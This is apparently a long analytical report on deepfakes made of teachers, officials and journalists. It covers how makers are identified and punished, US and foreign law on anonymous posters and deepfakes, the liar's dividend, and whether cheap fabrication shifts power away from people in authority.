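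The maker of a deepfake may be unknown to the public, to the target's employer, or to the police. The public never learned the names of the pupils who made the Carmel videos, but their school district and the sheriff's office knew them. The pupil who made a deepfake duet between a Texas superintendent and Jeffrey Epstein talked to a reporter, apparently without his district knowing who he was. The public did not learn Dazhon Darien's name for 99 days, but Eric Eiswert gave it to detectives on the first day.

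Strangers can't retaliate against the maker of a deepfake if they don't know who it is, and a school can't suspend a pupil or dismiss an employee it hasn't identified. A throwaway account is often enough to hide the maker from both the public and the school, because parents and head teachers can't order TikTok or Google to hand over an account's records.

Police can usually identify the person behind a deepfake, unless the company holding the data is abroad and ignores their requests. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58% of them, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police get digital evidence from abroad.

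Even successful attribution may lead to no punishment if the maker works for a foreign state, as with the Russian videos of James Talarico.

### What happened to the makers

The heaviest penalty prosecutors are known to have sought for deepfakes of teachers is an indeterminate sentence of two to three and a half years, for a South Korean pupil. He put the faces of five teachers in Incheon onto nude images and sent some of the images to other people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"I Now Doubt My Students"... Teachers Devastated by Student Deepfake Scandal*. The teachers found out in January, and prosecutors requested the sentence in June. One teacher told the court she was now afraid even of group photographs.

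The table sets this case beside earlier ones in which AI fakes targeted particular people.

| Target | Maker identified? | How | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Eiswert, Pikesville | Yes | Email, phone and network records | 99 days to arrest | Four months in jail |
| John Piscitella, Carmel | Yes, three pupils | School district's inquiry | About 3 days | School discipline, no charges |
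| Casey, West Country | Yes, pupils | Not reported | Not reported | Three-day suspension |
| Hannah, London | Yes, a pupil | Not reported | Not reported | Permanent expulsion |
| Five teachers, Incheon | Yes, a pupil | Not reported | In court 5 months after discovery | Prosecutors sought at least two years |
| Thomas Michael, West Midlands | No | | | Account closed, then reopened |
| Superintendent, Texas | Not publicly | | | None reported |
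| Welmoed Sijtsma, Netherlands | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | 180 hours of community service |
| Joe Biden, New Hampshire call | Yes, Steven Kramer | The magician he paid told reporters | About a month | $6 million fine; a jury acquitted him of criminal charges |
| Monika Tódová, Slovakia | No | Police could not trace the maker | Over a year | None |
| Rana Ayyub, India | No | | | None |
| Cara Hunter, Northern Ireland | No | | | None |
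| Dinko Gruhonjić, Serbia | No | | | None |
| Sadiq Khan, London | None reported | Police saw no crime | | None |
| George Freeman MP | None reported | Police saw no crime | | None |
| James Talarico, Texas | The network only | Researchers compared accounts and style | Under two weeks | X suspended two accounts |

The maker was identified in five of the seven school cases but in only two of the other nine. These figures don't show how often makers are caught, because solved cases are more likely to reach the news. An arrest or expulsion gives reporters a story, while a teacher whose school never finds the culprit has good reason to keep quiet.

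Suppose pupils make 100 fakes of teachers, and schools identify the maker of 30. If reporters learn of half the solved cases and a tenth of the unsolved ones, and report them all, readers will see 15 solved cases and 7 unsolved, and will think that schools catch about two makers in three. Reports about well-known targets are probably less biased toward solved cases, since Ayyub and Hunter were newsworthy whether or not anyone found the maker.

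Police statistics are less selective because cases usually start with complaints. South Korean police counted 1,827 deepfake offences in a year-long crackdown, pursued 1,462 (80%) and made 1,438 arrests, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025). The crackdown used undercover officers and covered sexual deepfakes of anyone, so a teacher in England who calls her local police should not expect the same success. The figures also leave out fakes that victims never discovered or reported. But they suggest that police can catch many makers when they make a serious effort.

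The consequences are often lighter than the arrests suggest. Police formally detained only 72 people. Teenagers made up 61.8% of the deepfake suspects, according to The Korea Herald, and many will go through the juvenile justice system.

### Why it is hard to hide in a school

Only a few hundred people at a school know the teacher, and fewer dislike her, so there are few suspects. A photograph from one lesson narrows them to about thirty pupils, and a joke that only Year 10 would understand can also rule people out. The Incheon pupil had persuaded his homeroom teacher to send him photographs, which would give a teacher who remembered sending them reason to suspect him.

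Pupils also make fakes to show their friends, who may tell others who made them. The suspects in Hunter's case included thousands of voters, opponents and strangers, most of whom had never met her. Those in Ayyub's case could have been anywhere in India or abroad.

In cases outside schools, too, perpetrators are easier to identify when they know the victim. New Zealand's first prosecution over deepfake pornography was of a man the victim had rejected in high school, according to 1News' *Attempt to close deepfake porn loophole to go before Parliament* (2025). In May 2026 a court sentenced the man, 21, to 24 months of intensive supervision, according to 1News' *Mum's horror at whānau photos found among deepfake porn images*.

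However, a small community doesn't always identify the person responsible. Some pupils at Thomas Michael's school probably knew who ran the anonymous account, since they sent it requests, but the account kept coming back. A community can also blame the wrong person. The boy with the worst disciplinary record will be the obvious suspect, and a school can suspend him on much weaker evidence than a court would need.

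### Unmasking an anonymous poster

An American teacher can file a civil suit against "John Doe" to identify the person behind an anonymous account. Her lawyer then asks for a subpoena ordering the platform to disclose the account's email address and the internet addresses it used. An internet address identifies only a connection, so the lawyer usually needs a second subpoena to get the subscriber's name from the internet provider. The subscriber may not be the person who made the deepfake. In the Pikesville case, the connection led to Darien's grandmother.

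The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so many American courts make the plaintiff show that she has a real case before they let her learn the name. A New Jersey appeals court set out the best-known test in *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), after a software company tried to identify people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The plaintiff must:

- try to notify the poster and allow time to object
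- identify the exact statements she is suing over
- state a valid legal claim
- produce evidence for each part of that claim.

The judge then weighs the poster's right to stay anonymous against the strength of her case and her need for the name.

Delaware's highest court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, wanted to identify someone who had written online about his "character flaws" and "mental deterioration". The court kept the requirements of notice and evidence but dropped the final weighing. It also excused plaintiffs from proving what the poster knew, which is nearly impossible while the poster is anonymous. Cahill still lost because readers would have taken the remarks as opinion. Courts in other states have adopted one of these tests or a variant, and some demand less of plaintiffs.

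A fake that frames someone should pass either test more easily than the insults about Cahill. A fake recording in which a teacher admits to hitting a child makes a factual claim, and she can swear that she never said it. A nude clearly labelled as fake is harder to challenge as defamation because it makes no false claim, so the person depicted would need another basis for suing, such as a state law on intimate images.

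The larger obstacle is money. If a lawyer charges $350 an hour and spends 40 hours on the evidence, the two subpoenas and one contested hearing, the teacher owes $14,000 before she has sued anybody by name. That is roughly a fifth of an average American teacher's yearly salary. Internet providers may delete the records in the meantime. If the person responsible is a 15-year-old, the teacher will probably recover little, because most states cap what parents owe for their children's deliberate wrongs. The suit may also put the accusation into a public court file under her name.

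Police can get the same records at no cost to the teacher, but only if they suspect a crime. A teacher framed by a deepfake may therefore get no help from the police and be unable to afford to proceed without them.

### Public officials and actual malice

A teacher who sues the maker of a deepfake for defamation has to prove more if she counts as a public official. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 award to L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, over a civil rights advertisement that got some details about the police wrong. The Court ruled that officials suing over criticism of their official conduct must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It reasoned that critics would otherwise keep quiet for fear of getting a detail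 wrong. A private person usually has to show only carelessness.

In 1966 the Supreme Court extended the category of public official to government employees who have, or seem to the public to have, substantial responsibility for government affairs. State courts disagree about whether this includes principals and teachers. A Maryland appeals court counted a high school principal as a public official in 1975, and Connecticut's highest court counted a teacher in 1992. Virginia's highest court ruled in 1987 that a teacher was not a public official, and Georgia's ruled the same about a principal in 1992. An elected county clerk almost certainly counts, but a temporary worker who checks names at a polling station probably doesn't.

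The rule gives little protection to someone who makes a fake to frame another person, because anyone who clones a voice to invent a confession knows the confession is false. It gives much more protection to people who share the fake. DeRay McKesson believed the Pikesville recording when he shared it, so Eiswert, as a Maryland principal, would have had to prove that McKesson was reckless, not just mistaken.

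In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects people who repost abusive material, because it shields websites and their users from most liability for content that someone else created. In 2016 a pupil in New Hampshire hacked a middle school's website and altered the page of a teacher, Debbie Banaian, to suggest that she wanted sex with pupils and their parents. She could not work for about six months. She sued people who had retweeted a picture of the page, but New Hampshire's highest court ruled in *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022) that Section 230 protected them.

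English law treats repeating a libel much like making it, which helps explain why Cheryl Bennett could win damages from a candidate who shared the clip of her.

### What an American school may punish

A public school is part of the government, so the First Amendment also limits how it can punish pupils. The Supreme Court first ruled on pupils' off-campus posts in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021). After failing to make her high school's varsity cheerleading squad, B.L. posted a picture of her raised middle finger on Snapchat from a convenience store on a Saturday. The caption swore at school, softball, cheerleading and "everything". About 250 friends could see the post for 24 hours. The school suspended her from the junior squad for a year, and the court ruled in her favour by eight votes to one.

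The justices gave several reasons to be sceptical of such punishments. Parents are normally responsible for what children do away from school. A school that controls what pupils say both there and at home could stop them from saying it at all. Schools should protect unpopular opinions. But the justices said schools might still act in some cases, for example against severe harassment of particular people or threats aimed at teachers.

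B.L. had not named her school or abused any individual. A pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a teacher targets a particular person, so a school could very probably punish that pupil. A fake that frames someone and floods the school's phone lines with calls, as the Pikesville recording did, would also meet the older test of substantial disruption. An absurd video of a superintendent singing is closer to B.L.'s post and to the MySpace profiles whose makers won their cases in 2011. A convincing fake that staff find after only five pupils have seen it is a harder case, because the school would have to argue that disruption was likely.

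Some states are updating school rules to cover deepfakes. Illinois passed a law in 2025 directing schools to include them in their cyberbullying policies. Daniel Krause, a principal there, told Banerji that the new wording should prevent arguments about whether the rules apply. However, the law can't give schools more power over speech at home than the Constitution allows.

Even a school with a clear right to punish a pupil may be unable to do so if the pupil leaves first. The Incheon pupil left his school before its committee on teachers' rights could meet, so he faced no separate school discipline.

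### Which laws cover which fakes

Most of the new laws on deepfakes cover only sexual images, so they would not apply to a fake recording like the one of Eiswert.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Sexual fake of a teacher | Framing fake of a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | In force | Yes | No |
| DEFIANCE Act (US) | Senate passed it; no House vote by late November | Yes | No |
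| NO FAKES Act (US) | Senate committee approved it in June | Yes | Probably |
| State election-deepfake laws (US) | On the books in 26 states; a court struck down California's ban | Generally no | Generally no |
| Intimate-image offences (England and Wales) | In force | Yes | No |
| False communications offence (England and Wales) | In force | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill (New Zealand) | Not yet law; committee report was due on 19 November | Yes | No |
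| Harmful Digital Communications Act (New Zealand) | In force | Often | Often |

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove these images and copies of them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal rule, sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May, according to Newsroom America. A teacher can request removal without knowing who made the image. But a deepfake can spread widely in less than 48 hours, as the Pikesville recording did across the country. TikTok took about 48 hours to remove the non-sexual videos of Anna Voyce without any such law.

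The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared one without consent, or who requested and received one. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence. Courts could let victims sue under a pseudonym, which would help teachers who don't want their names in a court file. Victims would have ten years to sue, but they would still have to find the maker. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026. Supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break, according to Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

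The NO FAKES Act would probably cover a recording like Eiswert's. It would create a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness, and make people liable for unauthorised AI replicas, according to S&P Global (2026). Its support from Hollywood and the recording industry suggests that the main concern was performers, but the right would also protect other people, including principals. Some senators raised First Amendment concerns before the committee approved the bill, as Weld reported in *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* (2026). Their concern is justified, because a broad right over one's own likeness could help a politician suppress parody.

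Britain has gone furthest on sexual images. In England and Wales, it is already an offence to share a sexual deepfake without consent, or to create or request one of an adult. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of supplying tools that digitally undress people and a duty to remove images within 48 hours, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Courts can also order offenders to delete the images. Northern Ireland, where Cara Hunter was targeted, was still preparing its own deepfake provisions in mid-2026, according to a committee letter from the Northern Ireland Assembly (2026).

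In England, a fake made to frame someone may fall under a more general offence in the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers sending a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to someone likely to see it. The offence came into force in January 2024, after the fake recording of Sadiq Khan but before the video of George Freeman's supposed defection. Freeman's case shows why the offence is hard to use. A person who wants voters to think an MP has changed parties may intend to deceive them without intending to distress anybody, which makes that person harder to prosecute than someone who fakes a teacher's racist rant to ruin her.

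New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2025) would add AI-made images to the legal definition of an intimate visual recording. Laura McClure, the MP behind the bill, said police currently have to prove that the maker of an explicit deepfake intended harm and often take cases no further, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). The bill's definition covers only nudity, underwear, sexual activity and private acts such as showering, so it would not cover the videos that made Voyce seem to disparage her pupils.

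New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 lets a court order a website to remove harmful material and to disclose an anonymous poster's identity to the court. Victims first complain to Netsafe, so they don't have to start with a lawsuit as an American teacher would.

American election laws cover deepfakes that frame people, but mostly when those people are candidates. Twenty-six states regulate deceptive AI material in election communications, up from five in 2023, according to the R Street Institute (2026), a think tank sceptical of such laws. Most of these laws require a label, which a Russian operation posing as a former pupil would not add.

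In 2024 California passed an outright ban on election deepfakes that also covered fakes of election officials doing their jobs. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement, challenged the law, and a federal judge struck it down under the First Amendment. X sued over Minnesota's election-deepfake law in 2025. Laws against sexual deepfakes are also being challenged, and in July 2026 xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on tools that digitally undress people. Masnick (2026) calls that ban far too broad, although he thinks people should shun the tools.

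A few laws are broader. In 2025, Pennsylvania made it a crime to pass off a forged digital likeness as genuine with intent to defraud or injure someone. If a prosecutor could prove that intent, the law would cover many fakes made to frame someone, including one made by a pupil at Justin Layshock's old school.

Legislators understandably started with sexual images, since a court can usually tell, without deciding any political question, that a picture is sexual and that the person in it didn't consent. A general ban on false recordings of officials would require the state to decide which embarrassing recordings of its own employees are genuine.

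### The defence of anonymous critics

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She had signed some of them only as "concerned parents and tax payers". A school official complained, and the state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. After her death, the Supreme Court overturned the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

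The argument for protecting anonymous critics like McIntyre is especially strong in schools. The people who know that a principal is cruel or corrupt are often pupils who need references from him, parents whose children he can suspend, or teachers whose contracts he can decline to renew. If they must give their names, many will say nothing. Public officials can also punish critics by suing to identify them, since a lawsuit can frighten a critic long before anyone wins it.

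Fabricating evidence is different from hiding one's name. McIntyre concealed her identity, but her leaflets still gave her real opinions. Someone who clones a principal's voice invents what another person said. A ban on passing off such a recording as genuine would still let people call the principal a racist anonymously, report what they had really heard, or leak a genuine recording, subject to the usual laws on defamation and secret taping. It would also allow obvious parody.

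This reply is right in principle but harder to apply to a particular recording. Before anyone knows whether a recording is fake, a principal who really said the words on it can claim that AI made it and demand the name of the person who posted it. If the court hands over the name and the recording turns out to be genuine, the court has exposed a whistleblower to the person with the most reason to retaliate.

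A principal could falsely call a real recording a deepfake to find out who posted it. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring the principal to deny the words under oath, with forensic evidence where possible, before ordering anyone to disclose the poster's name. The platform could then give the name only to the judge, who could ask the poster where the recording came from and withhold the name from the principal if the answer was credible. A principal who had said the words could still lie, but would risk a perjury charge.

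## Does cheap fabrication shift power to people who answer to no one

Courts and police deal with one fake at a time. Many people also worry that cheap fakes are changing who has power in general, and their worry amounts to an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost anyone can now make a convincing fake of a real person for very little money.
2. The people who make these fakes rarely face serious consequences.
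3. A fake harms its target even after somebody exposes it.
4. People in authority are more exposed to fakes than other people are.
5. Powerful people gain less from the same tools than people without power do.
6. Cheap fakes therefore shift power from people in authority to people who answer to no one.

The first two premises are partly true. A convincing fake costs almost nothing to make, but reaching a large audience is still hard. Makers usually escape when they target journalists and politicians. Schools find many of the pupils who target teachers, but often punish them lightly. The other premises need more examination, and the conclusion depends on what "power" means.

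### Harming someone and getting a lasting result

Power can mean the ability to harm someone or the ability to get a lasting result. Someone who throws a brick through a mayor's window at night has the first kind and can frighten the mayor badly, but the mayor still sets the town's budget.

Several people who made or spread deepfakes gained only the ability to harm. Rana Ayyub kept writing after a pornographic deepfake of her spread, and Jess Asato is still campaigning against undressing apps.

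Dazhon Darien came closer to a lasting result because Eric Eiswert never returned to Pikesville High, but Darien lost the job he was trying to save. The new principal had the same power over athletic directors that Eiswert had, which shows that a fake can drive someone out of a post without weakening the post.

But the attacker may only want to drive out one person. A pupil who hates his maths teacher probably doesn't care how much authority maths teachers should have, and if she resigns, he has got a lasting result. Combi's friend resigned over a film that did not show her, and Shaye Moss gave up election work. A fake can give its maker the second kind of power when the aim is to get rid of somebody, but it is a poor way to change a rule or win control of an institution.

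### Weapons of the weak

In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that small, hidden acts by people without power can achieve more than open revolts. Between 1978 and 1980 he studied a Malaysian village of about 70 households, where combine harvesters had eliminated two-thirds of the paid work for smallholders and landless labourers. The villagers did not rebel. Scott lists foot-dragging, pilfering, feigned ignorance, sabotage, arson and slander among the ordinary weapons of people in their position.

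Slander is the form of everyday resistance closest to a deepfake. Scott writes in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989) that a rumour has no obvious author but scores of people eager to pass it on, which fairly describes the Pikesville recording in its first days. He also points out that character assassination makes sense only where people share standards. The recording hurt Eiswert because nearly everyone agreed that a racist should not run a school.

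The villagers' most successful form of resistance was evading the Islamic tithe, which required them to give the state a tenth of their rice harvest. They left fields off the register, understated their crops, and delivered damp grain mixed with straw and stones. The state received less than a fifth of what the law required, though nobody had held a demonstration or signed a petition.

Faking a teacher doesn't get a pupil out of detention, whereas villagers who held back rice got to keep it. The villagers also hid what they did, while a fake has no effect until people notice it. Scott observes that open insubordination provokes a faster and fiercer response than the quiet kind. That happened at Pikesville, where the clip brought detectives into a dispute that the school had been handling on its own.

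The tithe resistance also depended on thousands of people doing the same thing, and on neighbours who kept quiet because they thought the tithe was unfair too. Darien had a private grievance. Scott does not count it as resistance when one poor person gains at another's expense, such as when a peasant ploughs into a poor neighbour's field. By that rule, the threats that strangers made against Ruby Freeman, a temporary ballot counter, were not resistance.

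A degrading fake is more like the extreme public insults that Scott contrasts with everyday resistance. During the Spanish Civil War, for example, opponents of the Church dug up the bodies of priests and nuns and laid them on the church steps. This redistributed no property and did not change the military balance.

Scott's model would fit better if fakes became common enough to change how teachers behave. He describes poachers constantly testing what gamekeepers will tolerate. If the keepers stop punishing people for taking rabbits, more people take them, until taking rabbits becomes a custom. Teachers who expect a deepfake after a detention might give fewer detentions, which would be a lasting gain that pupils hadn't planned. Staff at Thomas Michael's school did become wary of what they said and to whom. Researchers could use schools' discipline records to find out whether teachers who fear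 fakes punish pupils less often.

### Harm after exposure

Experiments support the premise that a fake can harm its target even after it is exposed. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky found that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had been warned. Two experiments in their *Seeing is Believing* used a one-minute clip of John Carter, an invented local politician, talking quietly in a bar over a glass of wine. Viewers had no prior opinion of Carter, so this design fits upward harassment better than the experiment about Senator Warren does.

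The effect may be short-lived, however. In an experiment that PsyPost summarises, fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Negative feelings towards the politicians had mostly faded by the end of the week anyway. If that is typical, a deepfake harms its target briefly and does not shift power to anyone.

One bad week can do lasting harm if somebody makes a lasting decision during it. The Agriculture Department pushed Shirley Sherrod out on the day the clip of her speech appeared, and Baltimore County put Eiswert on leave almost as quickly. Experiments that only show participants a video of a politician also don't measure the effects of late-night calls to the target's home or of having to teach people who have seen the fake. The premise holds for someone whose employer can act within days, and for anyone who has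 to keep facing the people who saw a degrading fake. It is weaker for a politician whose next election is two years away, though a fake released in the last days of a campaign could do a great deal of damage in a week.

### Who is exposed

People in authority are probably more exposed to fakes than others. Their jobs put their faces and voices online, make them enemies, and make accusations against them matter to the public. A faked racist rant by a boiler repairman would interest few people outside his town.

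Authority increases exposure only up to a point. Pupils are targets of sexual deepfakes more often than teachers are, though the risk per person may be similar. A president has far more authority than a principal but is much harder to hurt. The people most exposed to fakes that frame them for misconduct seem to be in the middle, with enough authority to make enemies and a superior who can quickly remove them.

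A faked accusation works by triggering the checks that restrain people in authority. Eiswert had to leave his school because his district took complaints of racism seriously, the police protected him but also investigated, and the press reported on all of it. A headmaster who owned his school and answered to nobody could have ignored the recording. Fakes like this therefore do the most damage to officials who are already accountable, which is a bad result even for people who want officials to have less power.

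### Older hierarchies

Sexual fakes fit the argument badly because they mainly target women, and often people with little authority. Women made up about three-quarters of the journalists in RSF's count. Casey and Hannah, whom Combi interviewed, were classroom teachers in their twenties. Outside schools, Russian propagandists attributed invented words to Haya Akbik, a former Senate campaign intern, to damage a candidate.

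On this view, a boy who makes a nude deepfake of a young woman who teaches him is using an old hierarchy, in which men feel entitled to judge and shame women's bodies, to cancel the authority her job gives her. The higher rate of sexual harassment against women supervisors is consistent with this view. If it is right, the fakes move power from one kind of superior to another, and the people at the bottom of both hierarchies gain nothing.

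The evidence supports this objection for sexual fakes, but not for all fakes. Eiswert, John Piscitella and George Freeman were men, and two of the three ran schools. Their attackers accused them of racism, threats or disloyalty, accusations that do not depend on contempt for men.

The objection also doesn't show that AI has changed nothing. Boys insulted women teachers long before 2023, but a 15-year-old couldn't hand round realistic fake nudes of one. A teacher targeted this way loses power to a boy who has less institutional power but already had an advantage over her that had nothing to do with school. A study could test how much this matters by comparing how often women and men leave their jobs in the year after pupils make deepfakes of them. If women leave much more often, the fakes are pushing them out of positions of authority, whatever the makers intended.

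### Parties and governments

American political campaigns and their allies had the largest budgets for AI fakery in 2026. By late October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks election advertising, had identified 220 political advertisements made at least partly with AI, at an estimated cost of more than $137 million, according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026). The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 election cycle. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81% of the 2026 advertisements and Democratic ones 12%. Only 27% of all the advertisements carried a label saying they used AI.

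Many of these were fakes of real opponents. Front Line Action, a committee aligned with Senator Ted Cruz, ran a labelled advertisement showing Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at game cards that read "Death to America". The Senate Leadership Fund, which works to elect Republicans, showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments and did not label the advertisement. Both parties used AI in the Texas Senate primaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Other AI advertisements were not really deepfakes, such as one in Alabama in which an AI-generated raccoon accused a candidate for lieutenant governor of sharing a bed with it.

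The 220 advertisements cost about $620,000 each on average. Most of that money presumably bought airtime, since an anonymous person can make a similar video for a few dollars. Even with cheap tools, a party keeps the advantage of being able to pay for an audience, while a person with a grudge has to hope that someone with a large following shares the fake.

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that total spending on political advertising passed $10 billion, so AI advertisements made up little more than 1% of it. Researchers at New York University thought these advertisements were better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing votes, according to eNCA. But money and volunteers are useful to a party, and can outlast the video.

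Governments use the same tools against private citizens. On 22 January 2026 federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. She had taken part in a protest that disrupted a service at a church where an official at the immigration agency ICE is a pastor. An account belonging to Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The White House then posted the same scene with her face altered so that she seemed to be sobbing, with a caption calling her a "far-left agitator".

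The White House did not disclose that it had altered the photo of Levy Armstrong, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). A Google watermark detector initially flagged the image as altered, The Intercept (2026) reported. Her skin also seemed darker in the altered version, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Levy Armstrong said the picture reminded her of how slaveholders disfigured enslaved people to frighten others out of rebelling, according to International Business Times UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*.

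The Minnesota activist could disprove the White House's altered picture of her crying because her husband had filmed her arrest. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that his video lasts more than seven minutes and that she never appears to cry in it. One agent was also filming, and when she asked him not to, he told her the footage would not be on Twitter. If no relative had filmed the arrest, she would have had only her own account to dispute the White House's picture.

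Officials posted the picture openly, so nobody had to trace the account. White House spokesman Kaelan Dorr answered the criticism by writing that the "memes will continue". In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, said that calling the picture a meme seemed meant to shield officials from criticism for posting it. Low-accountability actors can include people who post openly, and the staff of a president's social media account fit the label as well as any schoolchild does.

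The altered picture could also hurt officials with much less power. Federal agencies helped Bucks County by announcing that the Russian ballot video was fake, but such announcements work only if people trust what the government says about images. Each altered photograph from the White House makes it a little easier for angry voters to dismiss a county clerk's truthful denial.

People who accept the argument can reply that the powerful gain less from cheap fabrication, relative to what they could already do. Before AI, the White House could insult a protester in front of millions and parties could hire actors, while pupils had nothing more convincing than a crude MySpace page.

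This reply is right if power means the ability to harm a particular person, because the pupil's ability to do that has grown from almost nothing. It is wrong if power means the ability to achieve lasting results, which still usually takes money, an audience or an office. A political party already has all three and can use cheap fakes as well.

### The liar's dividend

Powerful people can also benefit from fakes they had no part in making, because they can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit, and their *Deep Fakes* (2019) explains that it grows as the public learns more about the technology. The excuse sounds more plausible to listeners who have heard about voice cloning, so lessons about deepfakes in schools and on the news help people to be careful but also help liars to be believed.

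Chesney and Citron expected cheap fabrication to favour people who already hold power, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that it shifts power to people who answer to no one. If people stop trusting what they see and hear, they wrote, "power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent".

Politicians dismissed real recordings as fake before voice cloning was cheap. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether such claims work.

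Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The study used four politicians, two from each party, none of whom was in office or running for one. Some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, invented by the researchers, that called the story fake. One version of the response stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. Another blamed the politician's opponents, to rally supporters. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

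The table shows how much each response raised support, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers in this field regard 0.1 as small and 0.2 as medium.

| Response | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
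| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. The figure was 32–34% among those who also read a false claim that the story was fake, so the lie reduced opposition by about a quarter. In another experiment, this kind of lie worked better than an apology and at least as well as a denial that did not mention misinformation.

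The lie did not consistently make people stop believing the scandal. Some participants may have liked the politician better for fighting back, or used the claim as an excuse to stay loyal. If so, proving that a recording is genuine won't fully cancel the benefit of lying, because some supporters never doubted the recording was real.

Politicians found it much harder to explain away video than text. That makes it harder for guilty politicians to escape blame, but it is bad for innocent people, because viewers who trust a video over a politician's false denial may also trust a fake video over a principal's true one. Schiff and colleagues note that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend either", meaning that honest denials may not work, as in Eiswert's case.

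These results may already be out of date, because the last experiment took place in November 2022 and cheap voice cloning arrived in 2023. Between the first experiment and the last, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Walker in September 2026 that the main harm from AI media is that bad actors can dismiss real material as fake, rather than that people will fall for fakes. His prediction is about politics in general, and testing it would require a new version of the 2022 experiment.

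The dividend also helps some people more than others. A politician who keeps enough supporters keeps the job, so giving them an excuse may be enough. A principal who really made a racist remark answers instead to an employer, who can interview the other person in the room and ask for the original file. Calling the recording a deepfake might delay the outcome, but it is unlikely to save her if the investigation is competent.

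### What honest whistleblowers lose

A genuine recording used to be one of the best ways for people without power to persuade those with it, such as a judge or a school board, to take lasting action. The recorder hidden in an Australian child's scrunchie is one example. If officials learn to doubt recordings, children and junior staff lose the most, because they often have no other evidence.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence at the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by saying that somebody cloned his voice. Such a claim can help the accused procedurally even if it never persuades the judges. In a small dispute, answering it takes time and money that the person who made the recording may not have.

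One proposed remedy is for cameras and phones to attach a digital signature to everything they record, which a forger could not copy. This would help people whose recordings are signed and hurt those whose recordings aren't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that once most authentic recordings carry a signature, a recording without one is more likely to be fake.

Suppose reporters receive 1,000 recordings of people misbehaving at work, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. If none has a signature, each is 90% likely to be genuine. If 80% of the genuine recordings and none of the fakes are signed, the unsigned recordings consist of 180 genuine and 100 fake ones, so each is only 64% likely to be genuine. If 95% of the genuine recordings are signed, 45 genuine and 100 fake ones remain unsigned, and the figure falls to 31%.

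A whistleblower has good reason to remove the digital signature from her recording if it could help her employer work out whose phone made it. Without the signature, though, the recording looks like a forgery.

Detection software can repair some of this damage. If it catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings, then in the case where 80% of genuine recordings carry a signature, 162 of the 180 unsigned genuine recordings pass the check, along with 20 of the 100 fakes. An unsigned recording that passes is therefore 89% likely to be genuine. But the software also flags 18 honest people's recordings as fakes, which leaves those people worse off than before the check.

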